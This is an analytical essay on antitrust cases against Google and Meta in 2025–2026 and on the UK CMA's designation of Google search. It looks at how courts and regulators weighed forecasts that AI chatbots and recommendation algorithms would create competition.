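The best-known forecast about chatbots and search came from the research firm Gartner, not from the trial. In February 2024 Gartner predicted that search volume on traditional search engines would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. This forecast is unusually easy to check because it gives a number and a date.

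Nothing like that drop had happened by the beginning of 2026. Revenue from search and related advertising at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 13%, from about $198 billion in 2024 to about $225 billion in 2025. This alone doesn't refute Gartner, because revenue can rise while searches fall, especially when a company has the power to raise prices. But Google also said that the number of searches was growing. It reported more than 5 trillion a year in March 2025, and said early in 2026 that people had used its search engine more in the previous quarter than ever before. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, still put Google's worldwide share of search at around 90% throughout 2025.

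Google has an interest in reporting growth, and its figures do not show how many searches there would have been without chatbots. They also include searches in which people read an AI summary and never visit a website, so more searches do not necessarily mean more visitors for publishers. Gartner could still be right that searches will decline, but for it to be right about the size and timing, they would have had to collapse in 2026 after a year of growth.

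Google also disputed what people had concluded from Cue's testimony about Safari. On the day he testified, it said that total queries from Apple's devices were increasing. Searches in Safari could have fallen while the total rose, because iPhone owners can also search through Google's own app. If so, the decline in Safari was poor evidence that people were searching less overall.

Chatbots meanwhile grew as quickly as their supporters had predicted. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later. In early 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some American users, so it now competes more directly for search advertising money. At the time of the 2025 hearing, shopping through chatbots was mostly an expectation.

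Google's own chatbot app, Gemini, also grew, from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 750 million by the end of the year. These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones, because many people use an app once a month but not once a week. Google also put the new technology in front of people who had never chosen to try a chatbot, through AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine.

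Apple's choices are especially informative, since Cue had named OpenAI and Perplexity as the companies with a chance to challenge Google. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. The deal licensed technology and did not make Gemini the default chatbot on the iPhone, but it meant that the most valuable distributor in the search case had turned to Google for AI as well. Samsung's decision gives more support to Mehta's forecast. In early 2026 it added Perplexity to its new Galaxy phones and gave Perplexity a dedicated spoken command, which Perplexity had not obtained from Motorola.

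The forecast that AI would let other companies compete with Google was therefore right about the technology and about people using it. The evidence so far is against the stronger claim that they would use it instead of Google's search engine. People seem to have asked chatbots many questions they would never have typed into a search engine, and to have kept searching as well. It is also unclear whether the technology will mainly benefit Google or its rivals.

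Mehta may still have been right to wait. He expected the market to change over several years, and the judgment took effect only in February 2026. A payment ban might also have done all the damage that distributors feared. But search has not become competitive without the ban, and Google's search revenue has grown, so it can afford to pay even more for defaults than it could in 2025.

### The appeals

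Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in October, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). On this view, distributors chose Google because it was the best search engine. If the court agrees, there will be nothing to remedy, and the dispute about AI and the payment ban will no longer matter.

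The government wants the court to uphold the finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Their argument directly challenges Mehta's reasoning, because he had found that Google's revenue came partly from the illegal contracts.

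The government has a difficult task because appeals courts give trial judges broad discretion over remedies. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit upheld the entire *Microsoft* decree even though Massachusetts wanted a tougher one. Showing that Mehta's hopes for AI were speculative would not be enough either, since he had two other reasons for refusing the ban. The government's better argument is probably the legal one that doubts about a remedy should be resolved against the company that broke the law. The court could then hold that Mehta needed more than an uncertain risk to distributors to reject a measure he thought could help restore competition. Google can reply that the rule concerns doubts about what the monopolist deserves and does not require a judge to ignore harm to Mozilla or the public.

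The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the case priority and hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court sends the payment ban back to Mehta, he can consider more than a year of new evidence about how chatbots have affected search, and will need to rely less on executives' predictions.

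## Google advertising technology, 2007–2026: two forecasts about one market

In 2007 the FTC let Google buy DoubleClick, the leading company in software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites, because it expected competition to stay strong. In April 2025 Google lost its second monopoly case, which was about this kind of software. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court for Eastern Virginia refused to break up the business that grew out of the DoubleClick purchase, partly because she thought AI might disrupt the market.

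### How a website sells its advertising space

When somebody opens a newspaper's web page, the newspaper's ad server decides which advertisement to show. It first checks whether an advertiser has bought the space directly from the newspaper. If not, it can offer the space to an ad exchange, which collects bids from advertisers' buying tools and holds an auction while the page loads. The ad server compares the winning bid with offers from other sources and shows the advertisement with the best offer, and the exchange keeps a share of the price. Google owns an ad server called DFP, an exchange called AdX and a buying tool called AdWords (now Google Ads). The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) quotes Google comparing this to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange. The case concerned "open-web display advertising", meaning banners and similar advertisements on ordinary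 websites rather than in apps, social networks or search results.

### What the FTC predicted in 2007

DoubleClick sold the leading ad server and was developing an exchange. Google placed advertisements on other companies' websites through its AdSense service and was testing its own ad server. The two companies were therefore potential competitors. Google might also use DoubleClick's ad server to push publishers towards AdSense.

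The Federal Trade Commission (2007) considered these dangers and voted 4–1 to close its investigation without imposing conditions. It made four main predictions:

- Competition between ad servers would probably increase, because Microsoft, AOL and the advertising group WPP had just bought rivals of DoubleClick.
- The young market for exchanges and ad networks was unlikely to "tip" to a single company, because it had dozens of competitors and most customers used several of them.
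- If Google tried to force DoubleClick's customers to use AdSense, they would switch to another ad server.
- If Google manipulated the ad server in its own favour, publishers would probably notice and Google would lose their trust.

The majority had better evidence than many forecasters. Ad server prices had fallen substantially, and some customers who did not want to deal with Google had already left DoubleClick. But the majority also argued that if tying products together worked, Google would already have used its search advertising to force its own ad server on customers. That inference was weak because Google's ad server was still a test version, and Google did not yet own the one publishers relied on.

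The majority was also stricter about Google's potential entry than about its rivals' growth. It discounted Google's ad server partly because Google was not "certain to be successful", but it did not require certainty that Microsoft or AOL would succeed. Microsoft and AOL had at least bought working products, which partly justifies the difference.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) made what she called "alternate predictions". She argued that Google would probably have built a strong ad server without DoubleClick, and that DoubleClick's exchange had good prospects without Google. She was most concerned about network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. If Google combined its search records with DoubleClick's browsing records, it could target advertisements better, attract more customers and collect still more data.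 She expected the merger to tip both search and display advertising towards Google, and suggested requiring Google to keep the two datasets separate for some time.

### How those predictions turned out

On 17 April 2025 Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, as Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) explains. She also found that Google had illegally tied DFP and AdX together.

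Google had made AdWords bids exclusive to AdX, and then let only DFP receive AdX's bids in real time. A publisher that left DFP would therefore lose real-time bids from a huge group of advertisers. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Response to Google's Final Remedy Proposal* (2025) quotes the ruling's finding that AdX then charged a 20% fee for well over a decade, more than a competitive market would have allowed, without losing market share. The ruling also found that almost every other ad server for publishers "went out of business or was sold for scrap", and that even Meta gave up on building one.

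The FTC's forecast failed mainly because the agency overestimated how easily publishers could leave Google. It foresaw that Google might tie its products together, but expected customers to defeat the attempt by switching. Publishers did find some of Google's policies unfair, as the FTC had expected, but most had no good alternative. KPMG's review of British mergers found a similar problem. Several rivals that officials had expected either never arrived or failed to grow.

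Harbour was right about the outcome but only partly right about how it would happen. Scale and data helped Google, but the ruling was mostly about its control over access to advertisers. Keeping the data apart would not have prevented the tie. Brinkema also declined to find that the DoubleClick purchase was itself anticompetitive, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The ruling therefore does not prove that the FTC should have blocked the deal, and Google might have become as dominant with its own ad server.

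The majority had admitted that predicting these markets was "not a simple task", and promised to watch them closely and "act quickly" if Google engaged in unlawful tying. That promise was the FTC's protection against a wrong prediction, and it failed. The federal government did not sue until January 2023, 15 years later, when the Justice Department brought the case.

### Why Brinkema refused to order a sale

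The government wanted Google to sell AdX, to publish the code that makes DFP's final choice between bids, and, if these steps did not restore competition, to sell the rest of DFP. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three proposals and accepted, with changes, most of the behavioural remedies the two sides had proposed. Her opinion remained sealed for about two weeks.

The judge thought a breakup would be too complex and require too much work from Google, and that data sharing and interoperability (making Google's products work with competitors' products) could achieve the same result. This account comes from *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the ruling. A sale did carry real technical risk. Google (2025) told the court that its system handled 55 million bid requests a second, and that a sale would also affect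 advertising outside the two monopolised markets. But the government had evidence that a sale was feasible, including Google's own internal studies of ways to separate or open up its products.

Brinkema also criticised the government for not securing a buyer. Several companies had testified that they were interested in AdX but could not commit before examining the business. It is hard to see how they could have done more, since Google had not put AdX up for sale. Her concern about who could buy it was more reasonable. During the trial she remarked that a purchase by Microsoft would need its own antitrust review, according to Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup*.

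Her legal objection was that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases. Google had cited cases in which courts instead ordered the defendant to supply the product on fair terms. The government replied, correctly, that the argument for divestiture was stronger here than it had been for Chrome. Chrome was neither a monopoly nor part of the illegal conduct in the search case, whereas AdX and DFP were the two products Google had tied together. The Department of Justice also noted in its proposed judgment that Brinkema had found Google liable for unlawfully acquiring both monopolies as well as maintaining them. In the search case, Judge Mehta had found only unlawful maintenance.

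Speed was a major theme of the closing arguments in November 2025. A court would almost certainly suspend a forced sale while Google appealed, but behavioural remedies could start to work within a year. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and delay any sale until well into 2028.

Brinkema had also said at trial that the market was changing too fast for anyone to predict what it would look like in three to five years. But as Digiday pointed out, if nobody can predict the market, a monitor will struggle to police behavioural remedies too. The government's proposal for DFP would have dealt with some of this uncertainty, because it required a sale only if milder measures had failed. Her doubts about forecasting the market are therefore a better argument against an immediate sale of AdX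 than against a conditional sale of DFP.

### Would AI weaken Google or strengthen it?

According to Montoya, Brinkema also considered that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display advertising, although she accepted that AI was at an earlier stage there than in search. Mehta hoped that AI companies would compete with Google, whereas Brinkema described a danger to the whole market. Websites that lose readers to chatbots and AI summaries have less advertising space to sell.

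Google had argued that AI was already changing competition and that display advertising was declining while advertising on streaming services, retail sites and apps grew. In an earlier brief, it had predicted the "downfall" of open-web display advertising.

The government forecast the opposite. It argued that AI had not produced a substitute for ad servers or exchanges and was "more likely to entrench, rather than challenge" Google's dominance. It agreed that AI products, including Google's own, were taking readers away from websites, but said spending on display advertising had stayed stable. An executive at the Daily Mail testified that display ads still provided 50 to 60% of its digital revenue. The government also argued that Google's conduct had discouraged investment and made display advertising less attractive, and that more competition might help reverse the trend.

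Both forecasts were speculative. The government based its claim that AI would entrench Google on the company's large investments in AI and the testimony of one witness. The government's observation that nobody had yet launched a substitute was stronger evidence, but only about the present. Later figures give some support to Google's prediction of decline. Google's revenue from advertising on other companies' sites and apps fell 4% year over year to $6.97 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which PPC Land attributes to changes in web traffic. Both sides could turn out to be right, because Google could become more dominant in a shrinking market.

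### Why a shrinking market can still be a monopoly

A market becomes competitive when customers can get the product, or a good substitute, from somebody else, which gives a monopolist a reason to charge less. A market can also shrink because people buy less of the product, but that does not give the monopolist a reason to lower its prices.

Suppose an exchange charges a fee of *f* for each dollar of advertising, running the auction costs it *c*, and publishers sell *Q*(*f*) of advertising through it. Its profit is

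(*f* − *c*)*Q*(*f*).

Now suppose that websites lose readers to chatbots, so that sales would be 30% lower whatever the fee. The exchange's profit becomes

0.7(*f* − *c*)*Q*(*f*).

The same fee maximises both expressions, so although the exchange earns less, its best fee doesn't change, and publishers pay that fee on everything they still sell. If a rival exchange opened instead, a high fee would drive publishers away, and the existing exchange would have to lower it.

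A shrinking market can even strengthen a monopoly. The customers who remain may be those with the fewest alternatives, which gives the monopolist a reason to raise its price. Newcomers also have less reason to invest, because an exchange needs many transactions to match advertisers with publishers well, and these are harder to win as the market shrinks. Low returns also discouraged challengers to United Shoe.

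A shrinking market can restrain a monopolist when customers are leaving because of its prices. Advertisers can move their budgets to streaming services if display advertising becomes too expensive, but they bore only 20 to 30% of AdX's overcharge, according to trial evidence cited by the government. Publishers bore most of it, and a newspaper cannot easily start selling space on television programmes.

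A shrinking market does affect the choice of remedy, because a slow remedy has less harm left to prevent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Google's monopoly causes $100 million of harm in the first year. Behavioural remedies start after one year and prevent half the harm, while a breakup starts after three years and prevents all of it. Over six years, the results are:

| Annual fall in harm | Prevented by behavioural remedies | Prevented by a breakup |
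|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $300 million |
| 4% | $222 million | $255 million |
| 20% | $134 million | $125 million |

The behavioural remedies do better than a sale only if the harm falls by more than about 15% a year. Google's revenue has recently fallen much more slowly, though revenue is only a rough guide to harm. The example leaves out the cost of a breakup, which would count against a sale. It also leaves out the years after the sixth, when a sale would still have an effect but a six-year decree might not.

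### The remedies and the appeals

Montoya describes these main requirements:

- Publishers that use DFP will be able to receive bids from AdWords without using AdX, and advertisers will be able to reach DFP without going through AdX.
- DFP must work with other exchanges in the same way as it works with AdX.
- Google must share real-time data from both products with competitors in the auctions, including Prebid, a free auction tool run by an industry group.
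- AdWords may not favour AdX and DFP when it places bids, unless doing so meets an advertiser's instructions about returns.
- AdWords may not create a direct bidding channel to DFP, although it may create one to competitors such as Prebid.

A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, rather than the 15 the government had asked for. Brinkema also rejected nearly all of the proposed protections against retaliation by Google, and she exempted DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, from the data-sharing and interoperability requirements.

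These measures directly address the tie. If they work, publishers will be able to change ad servers without losing access to Google's advertisers. But Google will still own products on every side of the auction and profit from favouring them. The government argued that only a sale would give competitors enough confidence to invest. Brinkema replied that structural remedies do not exist to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again.

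Brinkema's order gave the parties until 2 October 2026 to submit a joint draft of the final judgment, including both versions of any provision they could not agree on. Google has sought to appeal the finding that it broke the law, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). The Justice Department praised the remedies but left open an appeal over the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Appeals from her court go to the Fourth Circuit, which does not have to follow whatever the D.C. Circuit decides about Google's search business.

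## Meta, 2025: a rival that had already arrived

In both Google cases, the judge had to decide how much weight to give to competition that might come. In the FTC's case against Meta, the competition was already there. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 18 November 2025 that Meta does not hold a monopoly, mainly because its users had been moving to TikTok and YouTube. (The FTC's attempt to stop Meta from buying Within was a separate case.)

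### The FTC's case

Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC let both deals go ahead but sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had preserved it by buying two companies that threatened it. Instagram was already a social network, and the FTC believed Meta feared that WhatsApp would become one.

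The FTC defined the market as apps people use to keep up with friends and family. It included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app, MeWe, and left out TikTok and YouTube as entertainment. The case depended almost entirely on this boundary. With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent on these apps, far too little for a monopoly. With TikTok but not YouTube, the FTC's own economic expert, Scott Hemphill, put Meta's share at 54%. Boasberg thought even that was too low, since courts seldom find a monopoly below about 70%.

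### How AI changed Facebook and Instagram

Boasberg found that the FTC's description of Facebook and Instagram was out of date. By January 2025, looking at friends' posts made up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, especially Reels, which are short videos made by strangers.

AI was one of six causes he identified. The others were the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, friend lists full of people users no longer cared about, the arrival of TikTok in 2018, and a growing reluctance to post in public. The AI he meant was the recommendation algorithm, not the chatbot. Facebook and Instagram had mainly shown people posts from their friends. TikTok's algorithm could choose from all the videos on the app, using a person's past behaviour to predict what they would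 want to watch next. A new app could therefore interest people before their friends had joined, which removed much of Facebook's natural protection against new rivals.

Meta responded by copying TikTok. It added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and spent about $4 billion on the feature in 2024.

The FTC argued that Meta was neglecting friends' posts because users who wanted them had nowhere else to go. Meta's internal experiments suggested otherwise. When Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, the time they spent on the app hardly changed. But Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it. People said in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends, and time spent is an imperfect measure of what they value, but Boasberg gave more weight to their behavior.

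### What people did when an app disappeared

To decide whether TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market, Boasberg looked for evidence that people used them in place of Meta's apps. Meta had estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had installed TikTok were spending 17 to 26% less time on Facebook because of it. Other changes could have affected that estimate, so he relied more on occasions when an app suddenly became unavailable:

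| Event | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rises by 7% |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time in India is up by over 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram |
| Meta's apps fail for several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gains the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gains less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Time rises by 58–72% on Instagram and 10–12% on Facebook |

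The Indian ban is the most informative of these because it lasted. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, compared India with a weighted average of other countries where usage had followed the same pattern before the ban. In that comparison group, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%, so the ban appears to have doubled Instagram use. Some of the increase may have come from Reels, which Instagram introduced the same year.

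The 2021 outage of Meta's apps helped to counter the FTC's best argument about the market. The FTC accepted that Reels might compete with TikTok, but said this did not affect Meta's hold on friends' posts, just as a town's only supermarket would keep its power over groceries if it began to compete with pet shops. But Reels was still new when Facebook and Instagram went down, and people went to TikTok anyway. Users had also been leaving Meta's apps for TikTok before Reels existed.

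### The experiment that paid people to switch

Boasberg considered an experiment by List the best single piece of evidence. List recruited 6,000 people, recorded how they used their phones for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. For the next four weeks, one group earned $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while the other received a fixed weekly payment. The first group cut its use of the app by about two-thirds.

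YouTube gained the most time from both Facebook and Instagram, but that might only show that people already watched a lot of YouTube. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's phone time before the experiment. If an app had 10% of phone time before and received 20% of the freed time, its ratio was 2. A ratio above 1 suggests that people regard the app as a substitute and are not just filling their time as usual.

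| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

These results are very damaging to the FTC's market definition, which included Snapchat but excluded TikTok and YouTube, two slightly better substitutes. They also help the FTC by showing that Instagram was by far the closest substitute for Facebook, so Meta's purchase of it may well have removed important competition even if TikTok and YouTube belong in the market. But the FTC had sued Meta for monopolization, and without a monopoly, that loss of competition was not enough to win the case.

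None of this evidence exactly matches the usual legal test, which is whether a firm that controlled every product in a market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. For free apps, the equivalent is making them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. A ban or an outage removes the app completely, so even people who would put up with a few more advertisements have to switch to something else. Paying people $4 an hour is not a small change either. Boasberg acknowledged the gap but found that the results all pointed the same way, and that the FTC had offered "no empirical evidence of substitution whatsoever". The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the FTC, objects that he gave Meta's experiments "dispositive weight".

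Hemphill raised a further problem, known as the Cellophane fallacy after a 1956 Supreme Court case about du Pont's packaging film. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so by the time anyone studies the market, poor substitutes look like real competitors. Boasberg's best reply was that advertisements have too little effect on users to explain the results. People who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook, a much smaller effect than Meta attributed to TikTok. He also said the fallacy was a risk only if Meta was a monopolist, which the FTC had not proved. That reply is weaker, because the evidence was supposed to settle whether Meta was a monopolist.

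### Switching that had already happened

Whatever its faults, this evidence described the past and the present. Unlike Judge Mehta with chatbots, Boasberg did not have to predict whether people would use TikTok, because more than 170 million Americans already used it every month and Meta had rebuilt its products in response. His decision did not depend on an expectation that TikTok would grow further.

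The law firm Skadden, in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), advised technology companies to develop evidence that past or static market shares "are not predictive of future competitive dynamics". The ruling gives that advice only limited support, because Meta won by showing that an old view of the market was already out of date. A company that says its market share will soon stop mattering still has to prove a forecast.

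The ruling is also poor evidence that regulators should wait for technology to solve the problem. People had switched to a rival's product by 2025, but a forecast of such a switch can justify waiting only if the switch comes soon enough to prevent the harm. TikTok reached the United States six years after Meta bought Instagram. Boasberg did not decide whether the purchase harmed users or advertisers in those years, but if it did, TikTok's later success did not compensate them.

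### Why the date decided the case

Boasberg accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market when Meta bought the two companies, or even when the FTC sued. He held that this did not matter, because the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025. The law firm Steptoe, in *Musings on Meta*, calls this choice of date critical to his decision.

The date comes from Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg reasoned that if Meta no longer had monopoly power, it could not still be committing the violation.

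Boasberg judged Meta's conduct as of 2012 and 2014, when it acquired Instagram and WhatsApp. In a 2024 ruling that the FTC quoted at trial, he said the key question was whether the two companies were reasonably seen as nascent threats at the time, much as the appeals court had asked about Netscape and Java in *Microsoft*. The FTC therefore had to show both that Instagram and WhatsApp were reasonably seen as threats then and that Meta was a monopolist more than ten years later.

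The obvious objection to Boasberg's rule is that a company can break the law and escape any remedy if the case takes long enough. The FTC waited eight years after the Instagram deal to sue, and the case then took almost five years to decide. Suppose a monopolist considering a similar purchase expects a lawsuit to last five years and sees a 50% chance that new technology will end its dominance by then. The rule halves the chance that it will have to give up the company it buys, even though the public is harmed in the meantime. The rule also gives defendants a reason to prolong the case.

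Boasberg answered that he was bound by the law's wording. The FTC had proposed that courts should be able to remedy past violations that are still harming competition. He thought this "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but not the one Congress had passed. He also cited *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court said that Section 13(b) concerns future conduct. A practical argument also supports his position. An injunction is meant to change what happens next, and breaking up a company that faces strong competition could impose large costs for little benefit.

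A court could address that practical argument by deciding whether the company was breaking the law when the FTC sued, and considering later changes in the market only when it chooses a remedy. Mehta dealt with chatbots in roughly this way. A judge could then refuse a pointless breakup and still hold the company responsible. But this approach is hard to reconcile with the words "is violating" unless they refer to the day the FTC files its complaint.

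### The appeal

The FTC now reads them that way. It announced its appeal to the D.C. Circuit on 20 January 2026 and filed its opening brief in May. According to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the FTC argued that no other court had required it to prove a violation as of the date of the verdict, and that Boasberg had confused the choice of remedy with the question of whether Meta broke the law. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported the FTC, arguing that judging liability as of the date of the complaint deters anticompetitive conduct, according to MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC in Meta* (2026). A group of economics professors also asked the court to reverse the ruling.

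Meta replied in August that the FTC's reading of the Act was unprecedented and conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation supported Meta. The foundation emphasised in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) that the FTC had cleared the Instagram purchase in 2012. The appeal was still pending on 6 October 2026, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC was again urging the court to revive the case.

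Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that observers expected the ruling to be difficult to overturn. Even if the FTC wins the argument about which date to use for measuring Meta's power, that might not be enough. TikTok already had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020, three months before the FTC sued, and Meta had blamed it for almost a quarter of Instagram's loss of user time in 2019. The FTC would have a much easier task if the court measured Meta's power in 2012 or 2014, but the agency is asking the court to use the date of the complaint.

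## Google and Getty in the United Kingdom, 2025–2026: a regulator required to look ahead

American judges have some freedom over how much weight to give the future, but the UK Parliament requires the CMA, the British competition authority, to look at least five years ahead before it can designate a technology company for special regulation. The CMA made its first designation in October 2025, when it chose Google despite the rapid growth of chatbots. Over the following months, it also had to decide whether competition from AI-generated pictures would protect customers if two photo agencies, Getty Images and Shutterstock, merged.

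### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. The company must have a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA must also show that the company has a position of strategic significance, for example because many other firms depend on it, and that its market power is "substantial and entrenched". Unlike an American court in a monopolization case, the CMA does not have to define a market or find that the company broke the law. It must decide within nine months.

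A designation lasts five years. It changes nothing by itself, but it allows the CMA, after consulting the public, to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written specifically for the designated company. The CMA can revoke the designation early if the company no longer meets the test.

Deciding whether market power is "entrenched" requires a forecast. Under section 5 of the Act, in *Part 1 Digital Markets*, the CMA must consider developments that "would be expected or foreseeable" if it did not designate the company. As in the earlier worked example, the forecast has to assume that the regulator does nothing.

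The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains how the authority applies the test. Without trying to make precise predictions, the CMA starts from the company's power today and asks whether expected developments are likely to be large enough, and to come soon enough, to eliminate that power. This is similar to how new entry is assessed under American merger law. If the CMA finds no "clear and convincing evidence" that developments will eliminate the company's power, it generally treats that power as entrenched.

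Google objected that this approach reversed the burden of proof. The CMA replied that it had weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities, with no presumption either way. But Google had a point, because the CMA's approach favours designation when a company is powerful today and nobody can tell whether its power will last. In an American case about potential competition, the same uncertainty would count against the government.

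### How much were people using chatbots to search?

Google had handled more than 90% of British queries to general search engines for at least 15 years, and Bing less than 5%. Google argued that the CMA had underestimated chatbots (which the CMA calls AI assistants). It pointed to their growth and the "vast funds" that venture capitalists had committed to them, and said the CMA should also have studied share prices, research spending and the history of innovation. But Google had also called generative AI "a nascent space at an early stage of development and adoption", and the CMA cited this remark to support its view that the future of chatbots was uncertain.

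The CMA measured the competition in three ways, using figures from the chatbot companies as well as from Google. It published most of the figures as ranges to protect confidential data.

| Measure, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| All questions put to ChatGPT | 10–15% of Google's query volume, up from 0–5% in December 2024 |
| Questions that chatbots answered with the help of a web search | 0–5% of Google's query volume |
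| Google queries that produced an AI Overview | More than all the questions put to ChatGPT |

(Another passage in the decision puts all chatbots together at only 5–10% of Google's volume, which does not fit the first row unless it describes an earlier period.)

The CMA relied mainly on the second measure, because people who ask such questions are most likely to be using a chatbot in place of a search engine. The first measure is too broad because it includes requests to write code or draft a letter. The second is probably too narrow because it does not count questions that a chatbot answers from its training data. If somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of Australia and gets such an answer, Google may have lost a query.

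Neither figure shows how fast the competition was growing. The share of ChatGPT's answers that drew on a web search rose from 1–2% in September 2024 to 5–10% in June 2025, while its total volume also rose. Together, the ranges imply that these answers grew from no more than 0.1% of Google's volume to at least 0.5% in nine months, at least a fivefold increase. At that rate, they would match Google's volume within about two and a half years, well before the designation expires. That is doubtful, because growth from almost nothing seldom continues at the same pace, and part of the increase came from ChatGPT searching the web more often, not from people changing their habits. But low use in 2025 is not strong evidence that use will be low in 2030.

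The evidence on switching was more helpful to the CMA. In a survey of smartphone owners, 97% said they would most often use a traditional search engine for at least one of four common search tasks, and 17% said the same of a chatbot. About 40% of consumers used chatbots at all. In a more in-depth study of a group of chatbot users, most expected to use chatbots more in future, but all of them still used search engines, sometimes to check what a chatbot had told them.

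The CMA was not persuaded by the argument about investment. It noted that some of the companies Google named, such as Mistral, did not appear to be competing with search engines, and that the others had many uses for the money. It also read 11 investor reports. Seven suggested that Google was well placed to respond to chatbots, and six said that chatbot companies had not yet found an effective way to make money from chatbots.

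Google's existing advantages mattered most. It controlled Android and Chrome, paid Apple for default placement and had far more data than its rivals. It could also add AI to a product people already used, whereas a chatbot company had to persuade them to try something new. The CMA concluded that it was unclear whether chatbots would become a sustained and significant competitor, and that AI might strengthen Google's position. Judge Mehta had reached a similar view of the current market five weeks earlier.

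### AI Overviews and AI Mode in, Gemini out

The CMA also had to decide which of Google's AI products the designation covered. AI Overviews and AI Mode were easy to include because they are built into Google's search engine and Google agreed they were part of it.

Gemini was a harder case, and the CMA left it out. Gemini looks up Google's search results for only a minority of prompts, and it combines them with other information to write an original answer. In June 2025 its non-business users sent it fewer than 1% as many queries as Google's search engine received. The CMA found that some people used chatbots such as Gemini much like a search engine, but that the evidence was mixed and such use was still very low.

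The CMA promised to consult the public before adding Gemini to the designation, and listed factors that might lead it to do so, including how much people use Gemini to search and how closely Google connects it to the search engine. Google suggested that the CMA should reopen the question only if key facts changed, for example if Google branded, sold and offered Gemini together with its search engine and Gemini became the leading chatbot. The CMA refused to limit itself in this way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had warned that Google could easily change several of the features that kept Gemini outside the designation.

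Under this arrangement, the CMA can revisit Gemini's status, but it has not told Google or its competitors what level of use would change its decision. The CMA's September 2026 summary of its work on Google search did not mention a consultation on Gemini's status (CMA, 2026).

### The rules imposed on Google so far

The CMA proposed its first conduct requirements in January 2026 and had imposed three by the middle of June:

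- Publishers can keep their content out of Google's AI search features, and Google must attribute the content it uses more clearly, as Southern (2026), in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*, reports.
- Google must rank businesses fairly in its search results.
- Google must let people transfer their search data to authorised third parties, such as rewards platforms, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*.

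A fourth proposal concerns choice screens, which ask people to pick a default search service when they set up an Android phone or open Chrome for the first time. In September 2026 the CMA published a new version that would let people choose a chatbot. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said people were "increasingly using" chatbots "as their search service".

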